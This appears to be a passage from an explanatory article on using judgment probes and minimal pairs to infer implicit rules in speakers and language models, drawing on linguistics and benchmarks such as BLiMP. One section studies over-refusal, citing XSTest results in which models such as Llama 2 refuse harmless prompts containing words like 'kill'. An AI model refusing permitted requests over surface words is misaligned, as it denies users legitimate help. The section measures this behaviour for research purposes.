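# Eliciting a model's implicit rules through judgment probes, with lessons from linguistics

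## What a judgment probe is and why linguists rely on it

A judgment probe is a question or measurement that makes a person or an AI model evaluate an input, so that a researcher can infer the rule behind the evaluation. For more than half a century, linguists have asked speakers which sentences sound right and used the pattern of answers to reconstruct rules that the speakers cannot put into words. Researchers now use the same kind of probe on language models.

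English has such a rule about the word "that". Compare two questions:

- Who do you think saw Mary?
- Who do you think that saw Mary?

Nearly every English speaker finds "Who do you think that saw Mary?" worse than "Who do you think saw Mary?" Linguists call this a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, here a single word. Adding "that" makes the question worse only when it asks about the subject of the inner clause, the person who did the seeing. When it asks about the object, both versions are fine, as in "Who do you think Mary saw?" and "Who do you think that Mary saw?" A speaker asked for a reason might guess that "that" is clumsy after "think", but that wouldn't explain why the last question is fine.

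This strange rule is called the that-trace effect. In *Revisiting the COMP-trace effect*, Goodall (2025) points out that one would expect more trouble with questions about the object, because they have to connect "who" to a gap further away, across another noun. Linguists have argued about the pattern since the late 1960s and still do not agree on its cause. Speakers follow it anyway, which makes it an implicit rule, a regularity that governs judgments or behavior although whoever follows it has never stated it.

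### Why ask for judgments

Linguists collect speakers' reactions to sentences and work out the rules themselves, even though asking speakers for the rules would be quicker. Noam Chomsky gave the standard reason in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Every speaker has mastered a system of rules, but may be unaware of them, may be unable to become aware of them, and may describe them wrongly. Chomsky compares this to vision. A theory of vision has to account for what a person sees and the mechanisms that determine it. The person's own explanation of why they see it can be useful evidence, but it is not what the theory describes.

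In *Judgment Data*, the linguists Schütze and Sprouse treat a speaker's reaction to a sentence as a percept, like loudness or pain. Experimenters can't measure another person's pain directly, so they ask the person to report it, and they do the same for how good a sentence sounds. A judgment can be good evidence even when the speaker knows no linguistics, just as a listener's report that one tone is louder than another is evidence about hearing, whatever the listener believes about how ears work.

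Linguists have to ask people for judgments because studying what people say and write can't show whether a sentence is impossible or just unused. Most possible sentences never turn up. Schütze and Sprouse note that a sentence's absence from even a very large collection of text does not show that the language forbids it. Its presence does not show that the language allows it either, because people make slips that they would themselves reject.

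### Acceptability and grammaticality

The speaker reports acceptability, which is how good the sentence seems. Grammaticality is whether the sentence conforms to the grammar, and linguists have to infer it from acceptability and other evidence. Linguists often call these reports "grammaticality judgments". Schütze and Sprouse consider that term misleading because speakers have no conscious access to the grammar and so cannot perceive whether a sentence conforms to it.

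A sentence can be bad on one measure and good on the other. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". It is awkward, and most people would move "up" next to "called", but it breaks no rule. A harder case, lightly adapted from the same book, is "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend". Many readers will take this for a mistake, but it also follows the rules. It means that the students recognized the boy, the boy pointed out the man, and the man is my friend. The rules that build a relative clause have applied twice, putting one clause inside the other. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory, which has to hold two unfinished clauses while the reader takes in a third.

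The difference between grammaticality and acceptability rests on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance, which includes false starts, lapses of attention and mid-sentence changes of plan. Chomsky doubted that anyone would ever devise a test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical.

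A judgment is therefore a kind of performance too. Anatol Stefanowitsch makes this point in reply to linguists who dismiss recorded usage as mere performance. In LibreTexts' *Intuition*, he quotes Chomsky's later concession that judgments involve many factors besides competence. He argues that if linguists can infer competence from judgments despite those factors, they can also infer it from recorded usage. That seems right. Judgments give no more direct access to the grammar than recorded usage does, so the case for them has to rest on practical advantages, mainly that a researcher can choose the sentences.

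### Grammatical and improbable

Grammaticality also differs from meaningfulness and from probability. The classic demonstration comes from Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, who set two strings side by side:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order are both nonsense, yet any English speaker recognizes that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read it aloud with normal sentence intonation, but they read the reversed string with a falling tone on each word, as in a list. They also remember the grammatical sentence more easily. In 1957 it was fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason.

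That conclusion turned out to be wrong, although the distinction it was meant to support survives. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, traced the error to an unstated assumption, that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. Pereira built a small model that predicts each word from the word before it by way of sixteen hidden word classes:

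$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{next} \mid c)\, P(c \mid \text{current})$$

The phrase "green ideas" need not appear in such a model's training text, as long as words that behave like "green" appear there before words that behave like "ideas". After training on newspaper text, the model assigned Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed string.

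So a statistical model can rank this pair correctly, but that doesn't show that probability measures grammaticality. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) scored short sentences with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom have reason to mention several moons. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing, as well as on whether the sentence is grammatical.

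### Two ways to get a judgment from a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from everything before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole sentence, its string probability. For "The moon emerges", that is the probability of "The", times the probability of "moon" after "The", times the probability of "emerges" after "The moon". In practice researchers add logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

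$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n} \log P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_n$ is the $n$th word of the sentence $s$. Many models can also answer questions, so researchers can either compare the string probabilities of two sentences or ask the model which of the two is better and treat its answer as a prompted judgment.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences makes sense only if they are alike in everything else that affects probability. Hu and colleagues give a pair that isn't, "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The first sentence is the grammatical one, but "he" is a much more common opening than "Cordelia", which may outweigh the error at the end. If a model gives the second sentence the higher probability, that doesn't show it lacks the rule for English reflexives. A fairer comparison is between "He went to the store himself" and "He went to the store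 herself". Such minimal pairs matter more for models than for people, because people can at least try to set aside how likely a sentence is.

Prompting has a different weakness. Asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests more than grammar, since the model must also know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical", which would leave its grasp of sentence structure unchanged but make it unable to answer. Human judgments raise a similar problem. Schütze and Sprouse observe that when speakers sort single sentences into acceptable and unacceptable, it is unclear whether they all draw the line in the same place, or whether anyone's line matches the boundary set by the grammar. Speakers don't need to draw a line if they are instead asked to choose between two sentences.

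The that-trace effect is a good test of the probability method. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports a test on questions that begin "Who did you say that". A model that has learned the English pattern should then give "Sue" (as in "that Sue loves") a higher probability than "loves" (as in "that loves Sue"). Every model tested except LLaMA, a model family from Meta, strongly preferred "loves", which English speakers reject. Those models are well behind the systems of late 2026. The comparison is also slightly biased against them, because "Sue" is one of thousands of names that could come next, which is enough to make its probability low. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes fluent English follows the same rules as its human readers.

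### Three things a "rule" can be

When a researcher concludes from judgment probes that a speaker or a model follows a rule, the researcher may mean only that the rule predicts the judgments. The researcher may instead mean that something in the speaker or model works according to the rule and causes the judgments, or that the speaker or model can state the rule. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, as research on adjective order shows.

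English speakers prefer "big brown box" to "brown big box". In *Gregory Scontras*, a short talk about this research, Scontras (2026) gives the rule that the less subjective adjective goes nearer the noun. "Brown" is less subjective than "big" because two people will rarely disagree about whether a box is brown, but they can disagree about whether it is big without either being wrong.

Linguists test whether a rule predicts judgments by collecting more judgments. *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* (2018) describes how Scontras and colleagues did this for adjective order. They showed people phrases such as "the small brown chair" and "the brown small chair", asked which order was better, and used the choices to score how close to the noun people prefer each adjective. These scores agreed well with usage in large collections of English text (r² = .83, where 1 would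 be perfect agreement). Participants also rated how subjective each adjective was, and subjectivity accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the ordering preferences. A rival idea, that adjectives naming more essential properties stand closer to the noun, accounted for none of it.

All this could be true even if speakers don't compute subjectivity. Scontras's explanation is that a listener picks out the right box more reliably when the less subjective adjective narrows the options first, and simulated conversations support this. But that explains what shaped the language. A child could learn the resulting orders from other speakers without ever registering how subjective "big" is.

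There is direct reason to doubt that language models order adjectives by subjectivity. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) swapped the adjectives in 9,396 sentences containing double adjectives and compared the log probabilities of the two versions. They mainly studied Pythia, a family of models whose training text is open to inspection. The largest Pythia model preferred the original order for 88.1% of the phrases on their own and 91.7% in their sentences, so it has plainly acquired the human preference. But subjectivity predicted the original order only 69.3% of the time, while counting which order of the two adjectives was more common in the training text predicted it 86.8% of the time. The gap was wider for the strength of the model's preference, which barely correlated with subjectivity (0.07) but had a correlation of 0.56 with the counts.

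A researcher who tried a dozen textbook phrases on Pythia would have found that the answers fit the subjectivity rule, but would probably have been wrong about what produced them. The counts don't fully explain the answers either, since Jumelet and colleagues found that the models also order adjective combinations that were absent from their training text. Even a high correlation does not establish a cause. To establish one, a researcher has to change the suspected cause, by altering the training text or the model's internal activity, and see whether the judgments change.

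With people such interventions are rarely possible, so linguists look for sentences on which rival causes would produce different judgments. Goodall does this for the that-trace effect. The syntactic explanation is that "who" has to move out of its clause in steps, and when "that" is present, the first step is too short for the grammar to allow. The planning explanation is that speakers plan a clause with "that" as a separate unit, and a gap at the very start of a unit is hard to handle. Both explanations fit the four questions about Mary, but they make different predictions about "Who did hire Mary?", said without stress on "did". The syntactic principle forbids this question, while the planning principle allows it because the whole question is one unit and the gap comes after its start. English speakers reject the question, which supports the syntactic explanation. An earlier experiment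 by Kim and Goodall, on people who had learned English as a second language, had supported the planning explanation, but Goodall now argues that a syntactic account can accommodate those results too.

Even a linguist who is confident of a grammar may be making a fairly weak causal claim. A grammar describes the knowledge that speakers draw on, but not how they put a sentence together. Chomsky insisted that it is not a model of a speaker or hearer.

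Whether a speaker can state the rule is the easiest of the three claims to test. A researcher asks for the rule and compares the answer with the speaker's judgments. Most people cannot state the rule for adjective order, and Scontras tells listeners that they probably could not have explained their preference until they heard the explanation. A language model may have the opposite problem. Its training text very likely includes linguistics papers, so it could recite the subjectivity rule perfectly while its own choices followed the word counts. A self-report, meaning a model's own statement of the rule it follows, therefore shows only that the model can produce the statement. Establishing whether the statement is true of the model requires the other two kinds of evidence.

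### The procedure

The procedure has five steps. The researcher first constructs a contrast, using a minimal pair or, where several features might matter, a factorial design that crosses them. The researcher then collects a judgment from a speaker's report, a model's probabilities or a model's answer to a question. The third step is to correct for response bias, a pull toward an answer word, label or position regardless of content. A model that leans toward answering "A" will seem to prefer whichever sentence carries that label, so the researcher presents each pair in both orders. The researcher then infers a rule that would produce the corrected pattern, and finally tests the rule on new contrasts chosen so that it could fail. The guess that "that" is clumsy after "think" accounts for the opening pair of questions about Mary, but it fails this test when speakers accept "Who do you think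 that Mary saw?"

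## Designing contrasts that isolate one factor

The that-trace effect is supposed to hold for every sentence with the same structure, so a linguist who tested only "Who do you think saw Mary?" against "Who do you think that saw Mary?" would have learned about just those two sentences. Some rules also concern a combination of features, which no single pair can isolate.

### Building the items

Schütze and Sprouse recommend making at least eight wordings of each contrast where possible. For example, "Who do you think fixed the sink?" and "Who do you think that fixed the sink?" are one wording of a contrast that tests the effect of adding "that". Each wording has its own vocabulary and plausibility, and either can raise or lower a rating. An effect that appears across eight wordings is unlikely to come from something odd about one of them.

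Linguists call one wording in all its versions an item. A participant who rates two versions of the same item may spot the difference and start rating the word "that" instead of the sentence, or may find the second version easier just because most of it is familiar. Researchers prevent this by spreading the versions over several questionnaires in a pattern called a Latin square. For items with four versions, a to d, it looks like this:

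| | Questionnaire 1 | Questionnaire 2 | Questionnaire 3 | Questionnaire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | a | b | c | d |
| Item 2 | b | c | d | a |
| Item 3 | c | d | a | b |
| Item 4 | d | a | b | c |

Each participant fills in one questionnaire, so they see every item once and every version equally often. Together, the participants rate every version of every item.

Researchers then mix in fillers, which are sentences unrelated to the hypothesis. Without fillers, participants would soon notice how many of the questions contain a stray "that" and might settle on a fixed way of rating them. Fillers also help keep the rating scale comparable between people. If nearly all the test sentences are bad, one participant may crowd every rating into the bottom of the scale while another spreads them out, so the experimenter adds enough good and middling sentences that participants use every point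 on the scale. Finally, the experimenter shuffles the order, because people get tired and get used to strange constructions. If one version always came last, its ratings would partly reflect its position.

A language model that scores each sentence separately isn't affected by the previous one, so it needs neither fillers nor shuffling. (If a researcher asks a model many questions in one conversation, earlier ones can affect later answers, so it is simplest to start a new conversation for each.) Using several wordings, however, may matter more for models than for people. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, used sets of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. Within a set, people's average ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations. The steadiest neural model varied by 0.451,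 and the others by more than 0.5. These were small models, but the result shows that a single example can be misleading.

### Why one pair is often not enough

English speakers can ask about something deep inside a sentence, as in "What does Sarah believe that Susan thinks that John bought?", but they reject the shorter "What do you wonder whether John bought?" Linguists call the "whether" clause an island, a structure that a question word cannot move out of. The name comes from Ross, who described such structures in 1967.

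The obvious way to test whether a rule forbids moving "what" out of a "whether" clause is to compare "What do you think that John bought?" with "What do you wonder whether John bought?" People will rate the second question lower, but this may be because sentences about wondering whether something happened are harder to understand in general. Comparing "Who wonders whether John bought a car?" with "What do you wonder whether John bought?" keeps the "whether" clause in both sentences, but only the second has a question word far from where it belongs, which also makes it harder to read.

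*Experimental syntax and the variation of island effects in English and Italian* (Sprouse, Caponigro and colleagues, 2016) solves this by using all four sentences. This factorial design measures the separate and joint effects of two factors: the distance between the question word and its gap, and whether the sentence contains an island. The ratings below are invented. They are in standard deviations from a participant's own average, so a negative number means worse than average.

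| | Short distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|
| **No island** | Who thinks that John bought a car? (0.9) | What do you think that John bought? (0.4) |
| **Island** | Who wonders whether John bought a car? (0.6) | What do you wonder whether John bought? (−0.7) |

Without an island, the long distance costs 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With an island, it costs 0.6 − (−0.7) = 1.3. The differences-in-differences score is the gap between these two costs:

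$$DD = (\text{island}_{\text{short}} - \text{island}_{\text{long}}) - (\text{non-island}_{\text{short}} - \text{non-island}_{\text{long}}) = 1.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$$

So the island effect is 0.8. (The formula that Sprouse and colleagues print subtracts in the opposite order, which would give −0.8 here, although they describe the score of an island as positive.)

You can also calculate the island effect by predicting the worst sentence's rating from the other three. Long distance lowers the rating by 0.5 and the "whether" clause lowers it by 0.3, so if the two effects added up, "What do you wonder whether John bought?" would get 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. It gets −0.7, which is 0.8 lower than distance and structure together predict. A researcher who had compared only the two long-distance questions would have measured a difference of 1.1 and attributed all of it to the island.

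The subtraction also removes the effects of nuisance factors that nobody thought to measure. Suppose people dislike the verb "wonder". It appears in both island sentences, so it lowers both ratings and doesn't affect the difference between them. This works only if the nuisance factor lowers both ratings by the same amount. It can also fail at the bottom of the scale, where a participant who has already given the lowest rating can't rate a worse sentence any lower.

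A positive score could arise because grammar forbids the movement, or because a long distance and an island both draw on the same limited working memory and together overload it. Either would make the combination worse than the two separate effects added together. A score near zero would have been more decisive, because it would have left nothing for a grammatical rule to explain. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and assume the grammatical explanation in their study.

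The size of an island effect depends on the baseline sentences the researcher chooses, because each design subtracts something different. For islands formed by the subject of a clause, Sprouse and colleagues replaced the contrast between short and long distance with one between a gap in the object and a gap in the subject, because Italian readers could otherwise mistake where the gap was. *Comparing two experimental designs for the study of subject islands in Spanish* (Stigliano, Verdecchia and Murujosa, 2025) reports that factorial designs are widely accepted for islands generally, but that linguists still disagree about the right one for subjects.

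### From speakers to language models

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg brought minimal pairs to neural language models in 2016. They took sentences from English Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural, which gave them realistic pairs but only for subject–verb agreement. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to twelve areas of English grammar. It has 67 types of contrast, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

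Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words to produce 67,000 pairs. To check the pairs, the team had 20 people choose between the sentences in five pairs from each paradigm. The majority choice matched the intended answer on 96.4% of these pairs, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5%. On islands, it scored 70.6%, compared with 84.9% for individual people, and two other neural models scored slightly below chance (50%).

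The templates produced some implausible sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both members of a pair are equally implausible. This subtraction argument has the same weakness as before. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast, and they cite earlier evidence that it can affect people's choices even between paired sentences.

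BLiMP uses single pairs, but other researchers carried over the full factorial design. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, describe test suites of typically 20 to 40 items in four versions each. One suite tests whether GPT-2 has learned that "as" at the start of a sentence calls for a second clause:

- As the doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office.
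- As the doctor studied the book.
- The doctor studied the book, the nurse walked into the office.
- The doctor studied the book.

The model should assign a lower probability to the full stop after "book" when the sentence begins with "as", and a lower probability to the clause about the nurse when it doesn't. A model that assigned a lower probability to everything after an opening "as" would meet the first prediction but not the second. GPT-2 met the first prediction on 95.7% of items and the second on 100%.

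For islands, *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) used a measure much like the differences-in-differences score. It crosses the presence of a question word with the presence of a gap to measure how strongly the model connects the two, then compares that connection inside and outside an island. Later studies have mostly found that large pretrained models are sensitive to islands. However, the review in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that models have missed known exceptions to the island rules, and that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island when the test was stricter. Exceptions make good tests because a model that had only learned to avoid gaps in islands would wrongly give them a low score. For example, "I know what you burned after reading yesterday" is acceptable,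 although its second gap, after "reading", is in a place where a gap on its own would be bad. Wilcox and colleagues found that GPT-2 fell short on sentences of this kind.

### Pairs that are too easy

A well-matched pair can still fail to test the rule it was built for if a much simpler rule gives the same answer. In four of BLiMP's six paradigms for subject–verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb, so a model could pass by remembering which words tend to follow each other. The other two put another noun in between, as in "The key to the cabinets is missing", so a model can't pass by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. But in all six, the subject is also the first noun in the sentence, so a model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get a perfect score without any notion of a subject.

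To find out how common such shortcuts are, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for every paradigm, using only word order or the presence of a particular word. Their rules scored 84.35% on BLiMP, more than GPT-2, though the comparison is unfair to GPT-2 because the researchers knew what each paradigm was testing. The result shows that a high score on BLiMP is compatible with knowing very little grammar, but not that any model uses these rules. On Zorro, a similar test set with simpler vocabulary, one of the paradigms for islands could be solved by choosing whichever sentence had "the" as its third-to-last word.

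The remedy is to add pairs for which the shortcut and the real rule give different answers. For agreement, one such pair is "Under the books the key to the drawers is rusting" and the same sentence with "are". The subject, "key", is singular, but the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural. If a model still prefers "is", neither agreement with the first noun nor agreement with the nearest noun can explain its preference.

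Researchers can also search for revealing pairs automatically. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues asked people which sentence they were more likely to encounter in each of 90 random pairs from Reddit. Nine language models, ranging from simple word counts to GPT-2, predicted the answers about equally well, mainly because they agreed on 84.5% of the pairs. The differences became obvious when the team chose pairs on which two models disagreed. The team also used a program to alter sentences and increase the disagreement. In one resulting pair, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as more likely than "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people asked chose the second sentence. Such pairs are useful for finding where to build minimal pairs, but they aren't minimal themselves,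 so they don't reveal which feature misled the model.

The newer grammatical test sets mostly add languages, harder constructions and better human data. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) covers agreement in 101 languages, with pairs derived from existing grammatical databases. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context ("Nobody has ever left", but not "Somebody has ever left"). This seems to be harder than agreement. In Dutch, six models averaged 87.9% on BLiMPPI and 96.3% on MultiBLiMP. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set, went back to about ten handwritten pairs per construction. It notes that recent Dutch and Turkish sets include graded ratings from people as well as checks of the intended answers, so researchers can test whether models and speakers agree on which sentences are slightly bad and which are very bad.

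### Testing what makes a model refuse

The same designs work for rules unrelated to grammar. When a chatbot declines a request, it has in effect judged the request unacceptable, and a researcher can ask which feature of the request caused the refusal. The developers may have intended the model to refuse requests with harmful purposes, but it may have learned something closer to refusing requests that contain alarming words.

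*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts look dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. The unsafe prompts change the safe ones as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

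Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its original standing instructions, and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on prompts that put violence in a safe setting such as a video game, fully refusing 24 out of 25. Without the standing instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the problem to "lexical overfitting", in which models react too strongly to certain words.

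That is plausible for Llama 2, but the pairs can't quite prove it. They keep the alarming word and change the purpose, which tests whether a model can tell the purposes apart. Showing that the word caused a mistaken refusal would require the same harmless request without the word. GPT-4's results suggest that alarming words aren't the only cause of mistaken refusals. Its refusals were concentrated in questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, where the topic seems a more likely cause than any violent word.

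A 2×2 design supplies the missing comparison. The prompts and refusal rates here are invented:

| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary word** | How do I stop the backup program on my laptop so it runs faster? (2%) | How do I stop the backup program on my coworker's laptop so she loses her work? (70%) |
| **Alarming word** | How do I kill the backup program on my laptop so it runs faster? (22%) | How do I kill the backup program on my coworker's laptop so she loses her work? (90%) |

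Here the harmful purpose adds 68 points to the refusal rate whichever word is used, and "kill" adds 20 points whatever the purpose, so the differences-in-differences score is zero. With islands, that would mean there was nothing to explain, but this model has a fault, because one word makes it refuse a harmless request 20 points more often. Over-refusal should therefore be measured by the word's effect in the harmless column. The score can also be distorted because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%. If the model refused every harmful request, "kill" could not raise that rate, and the score would be −20 for that reason alone.

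A real test would need many more items, such as "shoot" against "photograph" and "execute" against "run". The harmful prompts also have to state their purpose in neutral words. If the coworker's prompt had said "destroy her work", both versions would have contained an alarming word.

It also matters whether the researcher replaces a word or adds one. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did both in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took ten words that measurements inside a small Qwen model had marked as especially likely to trigger refusal, and added each to the end of harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. But in 98.6% of those refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing what it took to be a different question. Their replacement experiment is more convincing.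 In harmless prompts that a model refused, they swapped one word for a synonym with no harmful associations, and refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Swapping a word they expected to be irrelevant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

Training experiments can show how a model might acquire such a habit. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests. Responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal", included an explicit refusal, while the other responses gave only the reasons for not helping. The models then became less willing to answer harmless questions containing the chosen word, but their answers to other harmless questions hardly changed. Since the training sets differed only in where the refusals were placed, this is good evidence that a word can become a trigger by itself.

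XSTest has become too easy for the leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, which leaves little room to detect the effect of a word. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a successor with 580 prompts of twelve types, with the words that might provoke a refusal marked in each prompt, and a second set that spreads the request over a conversation. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology, with 141 research prompts and 15 others that a model should refuse.

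With commercial models, the provider may also run a filter that blocks a request regardless of what the model would have answered. *RefusalBench* counts these blocks as refusals, which makes sense for measuring what a user experiences. Anyone trying to infer the model's own rule should log them separately, as Jordan does.

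## How far speakers' judgments can be trusted

Most of the contrasts that linguists argue over entered the field because one linguist judged the sentences and a few colleagues agreed. Such judgments may be unreliable, meaning that other speakers, or the same speakers on another day, would answer differently. They may also be reliable but not valid as evidence about grammar, because nearly everyone reacts to a sentence the same way for a reason other than grammar. Large-scale studies have found informal judgments more reliable than critics feared. Validity is harder to establish because linguists can't observe the grammar directly and check the judgments against it.

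### The complaint about informal judgments

Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, complained that the evidence in a typical syntax article was the author's own verdict on one sentence or pair of sentences, perhaps with an informal poll of colleagues. A single sentence can sound bad because of its particular words. But their main worry was bias, because researchers tend to explain away answers that don't fit, for instance by deciding that the speaker has a different dialect. Colleagues who know the hypothesis may use it to settle a hard case, and people who want to please the researcher may sense which answer would. Their longer article, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), adds that the context in which someone judges a sentence can affect the result.

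One of Gibson and Fedorenko's examples concerns questions with several question words. Linguists had claimed that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?" and had built theories on the difference, but experiments with ordinary speakers did not find it. Gibson and Fedorenko also mention a questionable judgment in Gibson's doctoral thesis.

In a published reply, Culicover and Jackendoff accepted that bias was a danger but argued that requiring an experiment for every judgment would cripple linguistics, especially for languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They compared judgments to visual illusions such as the Necker cube, which convince people without any statistics. They also thought that the experiment on question words lacked a control. It compared "what who carried" with "what who carried when", but not with "what who carried last week", which adds a time without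 adding a third question word. That version sounded worse to them than either of the others. If they are right, the original claim may have some merit, although their evidence was again their own judgment.

Neither critics nor defenders of informal judgments could say how often those judgments were wrong. The critics had collected only bad examples, and an error rate can't be estimated from a sample chosen that way.

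### Testing a textbook and a journal

Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 American English data points in David Adger's popular textbook *Core Syntax*. They had 440 people with no stake in the theories judge the sentences, using a yes–no task and a numerical rating task. At most 2% of the results disagreed with the book. That figure describes the book well because they tested every data point, but one would expect a textbook to use the safest examples, such as the ungrammatical "The bear snuffleds".

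For material closer to current disputes, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, turned to *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of syntactic theory. From the issues of 2001 to 2010 they randomly drew 150 sentences that the authors had marked as bad or doubtful. They paired each with a better counterpart and prepared eight wordings of every pair. One pair turned out to be a duplicate, which left 149 pairs, or 298 sentence types. They recruited 936 people online and divided them equally among three tasks:

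- On a Likert scale, participants rated each sentence from 1 to 7.
- In magnitude estimation, a reference sentence had a score of 100, and participants gave 200 to a sentence that seemed twice as good.
- In forced choice, participants saw both sentences of a pair and picked the more acceptable one.

In the forced-choice task, about 95% of the pairs showed a clear preference in the direction the journal article had reported, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave results from 85% to 99%. The 99% figure comes from counting any difference in the right direction, and the 85% figure from magnitude estimation with a much stricter test. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the 95% figure because forced choice detects small differences best and most resembles linguists' own informal practice. Eight pairs failed in the forced-choice analysis. In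 two of them, participants preferred the supposedly bad sentence in all three tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The 95% measures how often two methods agree, and Sprouse and colleagues avoid calling it accuracy. Linguists and experimental participants may agree and both be wrong, and the percentage doesn't show who is right when they disagree. It also covers only contrasts in how good an English sentence sounds, which made up about 48% of the journal's English data points. Many of the others concern what a sentence can mean or whom a pronoun can refer to, and agreement on those might be higher or lower.

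Sprouse and colleagues cautiously suggested that a 5% disagreement is tolerable because psychologists accept a 5% risk of a false positive in their experiments. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, found this comparison misleading. A psychologist who accepts that risk has at least run the experiment and measured the effect, whereas an error rate for a whole literature doesn't identify which judgments are wrong. The articles in the sample had about 33 American English examples each, so a 5% rate would put between one and two questionable judgments in the average article. How serious that is depends on whether the article's argument relies on them.

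Mahowald and colleagues then tested 100 more pairs from the same issues, with twelve wordings of each. In the rating task, 92 pairs showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and 92 did in forced choice. Of the 100 pairs, 89 showed the effect in both tasks and 95 in at least one. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the journal author's preferred sentence less than 60% of the time, assuming that such people weren't doing the task. That is probably true of most of them, but the rule also excluded anyone who sincerely disagreed that often, so it may have raised the agreement slightly.

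The contrasts in their results varied in size. In 52 of the 100 pairs, more than 90% of the choices went to the expected sentence, but in 19 pairs no more than 75% did. A reader of the journal could not have told the two groups apart, since an asterisk looks the same whether everyone rejects the sentence or only a modest majority does.

### When five people are enough

If half of the published contrasts are this clear, running a large experiment on each is unnecessary. Mahowald and colleagues propose a shortcut. The researcher writes five versions of the contrast with different words and shows each to a different person who doesn't know the hypothesis. If all five choose the expected sentence, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 75% of speakers would.

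Five answers can support such a conclusion only because the calculation adds what is already known about published contrasts. Mahowald and colleagues summarized their forced-choice results as a starting assumption, equivalent to 5.9 earlier votes for the expected sentence and 1.1 against. After $n$ unanimous answers, the expected share of speakers who prefer that sentence is

$$\frac{5.9 + n}{5.9 + 1.1 + n}$$

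For five answers this is 10.9 / 12, or about 91%. Without the starting votes, a researcher would need twelve unanimous answers to reach the same lower limit of 75%.

They tested the rule by repeatedly drawing five answers from their own data. On average, 54 of the 100 pairs passed, and only 0.2% of those had gone the wrong way in the full experiment. Pairs with a preference above 90% passed 77% of the time, so the rule would send nearly a quarter of the very clear contrasts to an unnecessary larger test, which seems a minor mistake.

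The rule is for researchers who are already sure of the contrast. Its starting votes come from judgments that an author believed and a journal accepted, so the rule shouldn't be used to test a hunch. It also doesn't apply to five answers from one language model, because the starting votes reflect how strongly English speakers agree with one another.

### Choosing the doubtful cases

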